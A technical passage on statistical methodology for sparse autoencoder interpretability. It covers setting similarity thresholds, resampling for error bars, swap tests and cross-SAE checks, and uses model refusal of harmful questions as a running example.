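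With real data, the developer should count how many unlike pairs reach each threshold instead of relying on a normal curve. The 0.3% figure for a threshold of 0.35 comes from the tail of the curve, where groups of features that fire together can produce many more high scores than the curve predicts.

### How uncertain the error rates are

Establishing a low false match rate takes many pairs. If none of n independent unlike pairs reaches the threshold, we can be 95% confident only that the false match rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below about 0.3% therefore takes about 1,000 independent unlike pairs with no false matches. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an SAE experiment in which a test correctly rejected all 16 controls. That result alone is compatible with a false match rate of up to 17%.

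Pairs that share an input are not independent. Thirty questions form 435 pairs, but one question with an unusual profile affects 29 of them. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 and half of their variance comes from differences between individual questions, the standard error of the average score is about 0.015. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.004, almost four times too small.

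The solution is to resample inputs rather than pairs. The developer draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rates from the pairs these questions form, leaving out any question paired with a copy of itself. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for each error rate. If the data include several versions of each question, such as paraphrases or translations, the developer should keep all versions of a question together.

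*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* shows how much repeated features can increase the uncertainty of an estimate. At layer 31, Karne had 2,236 feature-sentence combinations, but the same features appeared in many of them. In 81.3% of the combinations, the feature did not fire on an unrelated English sentence. Resampling features instead of combinations gave a 95% range from 66.1% to 96.2%. If all the combinations had been independent, the range would have been only about three percentage points wide.

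Testing many layers also raises the chance of a false match. If a threshold has a false match rate of 1% at each of 62 layers and the layers are independent, an unlike pair has a 46% chance of reaching the threshold at at least one layer. Scores at neighboring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 1%.

Developers who report the highest score across layers should also take the highest score for each unlike pair, and set the threshold from those maximums. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this approach to search for features that respond differently to two groups of prompts. It compares the largest difference among all features with the largest difference from each of many random shuffles of the group labels. Because both are maximums, it doesn't matter which feature produced them.

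### Leaving some pairs undecided

The developer can leave some pairs undecided by using two thresholds, such as 0.25 and 0.35. Pairs below 0.25 count as unlike, pairs above 0.35 count as alike, and those in between remain undecided. Of the 1,000 pairs in the illustration, about 893 would count as unlike, 34 as alike and 73 as undecided. Only about one in six of the undecided pairs is truly alike.

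The developer can run the model on the undecided inputs or measure the effects of their features, which would take too much compute for all 1,000 pairs. The undecided band should be wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the thresholds. If resampling the inputs moves the upper threshold between 0.32 and 0.38, only pairs above 0.38 should count as alike.

### When to set the threshold again

A threshold applies only to inputs like those the developer used to choose it. In Karne's earlier study, unrelated sentences in the same language and script had an average Jaccard index of 0.28, compared with 0.13 in the illustration. With an average of 0.28 and the illustration's standard deviation of 0.08, 65% of unrelated pairs would reach a threshold of 0.25, and 19% would reach 0.35.

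A new model, SAE, language, text length, prompt format or surrounding context is a reason to repeat the procedure for choosing the threshold. Changes in context and formatting deserve particular attention because *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* found that they alter the set of active features more than small edits to the wording do. A threshold chosen on single questions may reject nearly every match in long conversations.

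A developer can easily check whether the threshold is too low for new inputs by pairing those inputs at random and counting how many of these unrelated pairs reach it. At a false match rate of 0.3%, about 3 in 1,000 should. If 20 do, the threshold is too low. This check cannot detect a fall in the true match rate, so the developer also needs some new pairs that are alike.

### Cutoffs in published work

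Most published cutoffs for SAEs apply to pairs of features, which are compared by whether they fire on the same tokens or point in the same direction. The values therefore do not carry over to pairs of inputs, but the methods researchers used to choose them are still useful.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared features from two small language models, the state space model Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m. They recorded where each feature fired in 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, then matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard index. The matches scored from 0.234 to 0.411. They called a Mamba feature "aligned" if its score was above 0.35, and 99.98% of them qualified.

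Nagaraj and colleagues based the cutoff on the range of scores they observed. They describe it as a way to divide their data, not as an absolute standard, and say that future work should compare it with random pairs of features. Without that comparison, the 99.98% is hard to interpret. Two unrelated features that each fire on 52% of tokens would have an expected Jaccard index of 0.35, and taking the best of 32,768 candidates raises the scores further. Mendoza-Smith calls features "shared" only above 0.5, a cutoff that would leave all of the Mamba features without a counterpart.

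The research group EleutherAI set its cutoff by comparing two ways of matching features. It trained two SAEs on the same data from different random initializations, then paired their features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time maximizing the average cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.72 for features that got the same partner both times and 0.33 for the others. EleutherAI required a similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions because this excluded over 99% of the features whose partners differed. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 53% of their features.

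If disagreement between the methods indicates a bad match, this cutoff keeps the false match rate low. It does not establish a true match rate. Features on which the methods agreed averaged 0.72, so the cutoff probably rejects many good matches.

Even a well-founded cutoff can give different results in a new setting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also uses 0.7, for decoder directions only, to find which features of a small SAE recur in larger ones. When the small SAE had 4,096 features, 73% of them recurred with 32 active per input, and 59% with 128 active. In the work on attribution graphs described earlier, Li used a stricter cutoff of 0.9, and the share of matching features depended on how long the SAEs had trained. About 20% of features matched after training on 200 million activations, but less than 1% matched when the SAEs were trained repeatedly on a sample of 12,288.

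The cutoff also depends on what a match is supposed to show. For decoder directions, EleutherAI's criterion led to a cutoff of 0.7, while the cutoff fitted to predict whether removing either feature has nearly the same effect on an image model was 0.96.

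## Testing whether a high score means the same processing

If the alike pairs mostly share a topic and the unlike pairs don't, a threshold on a metric that detects only topics will still separate them with low error rates. But the developer needs a score that tracks how the model arrives at its answer.

### Two ways a score can mislead

Two prompts can have a high overlap score even though the model processes them differently. For example, prompts A and B are both questions about household cleaners, and their active features have a Jaccard index of 0.71, but feature 6 makes the model refuse A and feature 7 makes it answer B.

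The other error is a low score for two prompts that the model processes in the same way. Suppose the SAE had split feature 6 into one feature for dangerous chemicals and another for break-ins, and later layers responded to both in the same way. The Jaccard index of A and C would fall from 0.38 to 0.22, although the model would refuse both questions for the same reason.

For the safety argument, the first error is worse, just as a false match is worse than a missed one.

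### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether low overlap means different processing. In their copying task, a model is given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and used each set to find a circuit, meaning a set of connections between model components. Across five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

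The table shows the average Jaccard index of the connections in two circuits.

| Model | Same band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The gap between the columns is small but statistically reliable in every model. These scores alone do not establish that the largest model copies rare and common words in different ways.

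Further tests contradict this. Connections found using only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they did on that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the activation vector at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into another. At the best layer, every model except the smallest switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The results were almost the same whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones.

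The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this is because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling an answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six models, separate groups of components handled the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

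Researchers have to compare a low score with the score for repeated searches under the same condition. In the Pythia models, circuits from different bands scored 95% to 97% as high as circuits from the same band, but in the two-rule models, circuits for different rules scored only 27% as high as circuits for the same rule.

In the study of task variants by Rai and colleagues, overlap also only weakly predicted whether a circuit would work on the other variant. The median Jaccard index of two circuits was 0.45 when neither worked on the other's variant, 0.55 when one did and 0.54 when both did. Overlap was a better predictor in a task where Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a given box. It fell from 0.60–0.76 for neighboring positions in the list to 0.41 for the first and eighth positions, and the circuits also transferred less well as the distance grew.

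### The same component with different signals

High overlap can also be misleading when comparing circuits. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They wrote 3,000 prompts using 15 wordings and two orders of the names, traced a separate circuit for each prompt the model got right, and clustered the circuits by Jaccard index.

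They described the circuits at three levels of detail: the components, the connections between components, and the connections with the specific signal each one carries. The clusters tended to match the prompt formats better as the descriptions became more detailed. At the most detailed level, GPT-2's circuits split by the order of the names, and Pythia-160M's split by wording. Gemma 2 2B's circuits didn't closely follow either.

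One attention head in GPT-2 moves the correct name to the output whether that name comes first or second. When the name comes second, the head responds to a signal that marks the second item in a pair, but when it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. If we compared only which components are used in each order, this head would count as a match. Franco and colleagues also found different heads that carried closely matching signals in the two orders, and these would count as a mismatch.

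However, clusters that match prompt formats do not prove that the processing differs. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one format work on the other.

### What carries over to SAE features

Both studies compare circuit components, not SAE features, and Bayat Makou and colleagues say they did not test features inside a component, so the studies' scores can't serve as reference values for SAE profiles. One cause of low overlap in the studies also may not apply to SAEs. The studies' search removes connections one at a time, so a tiny difference can determine which of two equally good connections remains. An SAE produces the same active set whenever it encodes the same vector, although separate training runs can produce different dictionaries.

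Comparisons of SAE features still need functional tests. SAE features are more detailed than whole components, so they may reveal differences in processing that a list of components hides, but they may also separate prompts that differ only in wording. Changing the features and observing the output can distinguish these cases, which an overlap score can't do.

### A swap test

The most direct test is to copy the shared features' activations from one input to the other. Suppose the model refuses input A and answers input B. If the shared features determined both responses, setting them to their B values while the model processes A should push it toward answering.

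In the running example, a high score does not mean the same processing. Swapping features 1 to 5 leaves the refusal measure m close to 4.0, because they have similar activations on both inputs and little effect. Swapping features 6 and 7, which A and B do not share, lowers m by about 6.0 if their effects are additive, and the model answers. The high Jaccard index for A and B therefore reflects their shared topic.

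A direct swap is less informative for A and C, because the model refuses both and the shared features have nearly the same activations. The output would hardly change whatever those features did. The developer can solve this by adding a harmless counterpart to C, such as a question D about changing the lock on one's own front door, and swapping across topics:

1. List the features that are active on both A and C. In the example, these are features 1, 2 and 6.
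2. Run the model on A with the activations these features have on D, and on C with the activations they have on B. Shared processing predicts that m will fall by a similar amount in both runs.
3. Run the model on B with the activations from C, and on D with the activations from A. Shared processing predicts that m will rise by a similar amount in both runs.
4. Repeat all four runs with random features that have similar firing rates.

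If feature 6 is off on D, step 2 should lower m on A from 4.0 to about 1.0, and m on C should also fall by about 3.0.

A random feature that fires on 1% of inputs is off on both of two unrelated inputs about 98% of the time, so swapping its activation would usually change nothing. When the test lowers activations, the control features should therefore be active on that input. When it raises them, any features with a similar firing rate will do. The control changes should also be similar in size to the real ones. With 100 random sets, the real swap should move m further in the predicted direction than at least 95 of them do.

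Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a simpler random control in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026). They identified the SAE features that changed most when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems. Zeroing these features quickly lowered the model's math accuracy, while zeroing random features left most of it intact.

The developer should run the swap on both high-scoring and low-scoring pairs. It counts against the metric if high-scoring pairs do no better than the random control, or if low-scoring pairs pass as often as high-scoring ones.

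A successful swap shows that later layers use the features in the same way on both inputs, but earlier layers could still have computed them differently. A failed swap is also ambiguous, because other features may carry the same information. If swapping the whole activation vector works but swapping the shared features doesn't, the shared features leave out something important.

No published study seems to have run this test on SAE features shared by pairs of inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues ran a similar test in their work on how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, but they swapped a learned part of the activation vector rather than SAE features.

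### Predicting behavior

A second test checks whether the score predicts behavior across many pairs of inputs. The developer records whether the model refuses each input, then computes the SAE score and a text similarity for every pair. Text similarity can be the share of words the two inputs have in common, or the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent a text's meaning.

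The developer then calculates the AUROC of each score, which is the chance that a random pair with the same behavior scores higher than a random pair with different behavior. If text similarity reaches 0.70 and the SAE score reaches 0.71, the SAE adds almost nothing. The most informative pairs are those for which text similarity gives the wrong prediction, as it does for A, B and C, where set overlap gives the same wrong prediction.

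Simple accuracy can be misleading. If the model refuses 90% of the inputs, always predicting that two inputs get the same response would be right for 82% of random pairs. It is better to use inputs of which the model refuses about half.

Effect profiles need a stricter baseline, because computing them requires running the model on both inputs and recording m. If m is 4.0 on both, the model will probably refuse both, whatever their profiles look like. The developer can instead test whether the profiles predict something that m does not, such as whether the same rewording stops both refusals. This test also helps identify pairs that the model refuses for different reasons.

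The test counts against the metric if, on new inputs, the metric predicts agreement no better than text similarity does, or does not improve a prediction based on text similarity. The new inputs should include unfamiliar kinds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), features chosen on one dataset to detect whether a question was answerable varied greatly in how well they worked on others.

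No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether SAE overlap between two inputs predicts that a model will behave alike on both. *PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied how to choose the worked examples placed in a prompt before a question. Each method picked from the same candidate sets of one, two, four or eight examples. The table shows the model's accuracy with the chosen examples, averaged over four classification datasets and all four set sizes.

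| How the examples were chosen | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.6% | 68.9% |
| Shared words | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Sentence embeddings | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Cosine similarity of SAE profiles | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| SAE features weighted by usefulness | 72.2% | 75.5% |

Plain cosine similarity on SAE profiles was about as good as sentence embeddings, which do not use the model's internal state. The last method did better by giving weight to features whose activation had correlated with how much a set of examples helped. Hao and colleagues learned these weights from 64 labeled questions, an advantage the other methods in the table lacked. The result suggests that a similarity score will predict behavior better if it emphasizes features related to that behavior, but the experiment tested the choice of examples, not agreement between two inputs.

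Two other studies compare groups of inputs. Zhang and colleagues predicted how training on math would change three models' performance in other subjects. They identified 100 features that changed when they put worked math examples in the prompt, then measured how strongly each subject's questions engaged these features. The correlation with the actual changes in performance was above 0.7 for all three.

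*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the 25 features most related to reasoning on each dataset. GPQA (science questions) and BBH (varied reasoning tasks) had the highest overlap, at 0.28, or about 11 shared features. Intervening on the feature found with GPQA improved performance on BBH, as the overlap would suggest, but not on GPQA itself.

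### When the metrics disagree

Disagreement between metrics can help to explain how two inputs differ. Each pattern suggests a different follow-up test.

| Pattern | Likely reason | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High set overlap, low effect similarity | Shared topic, but different features drive the output | Swap the features that only one input activates |
| Low set overlap, high effect similarity | A few shared features drive the output | Swap those features across topics |
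| High cosine, low set overlap | One strong feature dominates, often an always-on one | Remove it and compute the cosine again |
| High set overlap, low cosine | Same features in different proportions | Measure the effects of the features that differ most in strength |
| Low cosine, high corrected cosine | Different features with similar directions | Replace one with the other and see whether the output stays the same |
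| High weighted Jaccard on absolute effects, negative cosine on signed effects | Same features push the output in opposite directions | Remove the main features on each input |
| All scores high, different behavior | The difference is at another layer or token, or in the SAE's error | Compare other positions and measure the effect of the error |
| All scores low, same behavior | Different processing, or different features doing one job | Swap the whole activation vector across topics |

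A and B show the first pattern, and A and C show the second. For a question about refusal, the effect scores deserve more weight if the developer has checked the output measure, the largest effects and possible redundancy.

The last pattern, low scores for two inputs that produce the same response, is the hardest to interpret. If swapping their whole vectors works in both directions, the inputs probably share processing that the SAE divides among different features. If the swap fails, the low scores may be right, and the model may produce the same response in two different ways.

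### Repeating the comparison with a second SAE

The conclusion can also depend on which SAE the developer uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. By EleutherAI's 0.7 criterion, only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

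The score also depends on the type of SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares the features selected for different tasks that require using information in the prompt. The highest Jaccard index between two tasks' features was 0.40 with a TopK SAE and 0.13 with a ReLU SAE.

The second SAE should be trained on the same layer as the first, with the same type, width and L0, and differ only in its random starting values. Adding a third SAE of another type makes the check stricter. The developer doesn't need to match features between SAEs, because each comparison uses two profiles from the same SAE. They set a separate threshold for each SAE, then compare the verdicts.

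Two SAEs can agree on most pairs by chance. If each independently classifies 5% of pairs as alike, they will agree on 90.5% of pairs. A better measure is the share of pairs classified as alike by both SAEs among those classified as alike by at least one. If each SAE classifies 50 of 1,000 pairs as alike and 40 of those pairs are the same, this share is 40/60, or 67%, compared with less than 3% by chance.

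If the verdict on A and C changes, the developer should look for a counterpart to feature 6 in the second SAE. The second SAE may have split the feature in two, which would lower the overlap even though the model is unchanged. The developer can repeat the swap test with the second SAE's features to check whether they still control the refusal on both questions.

If the two SAEs give the same result, it is less likely to depend on one dictionary, but it can still be wrong. Both SAEs may have many features for household cleaners and only one for refusal. Set overlap will then rate A as closer to B with either SAE.
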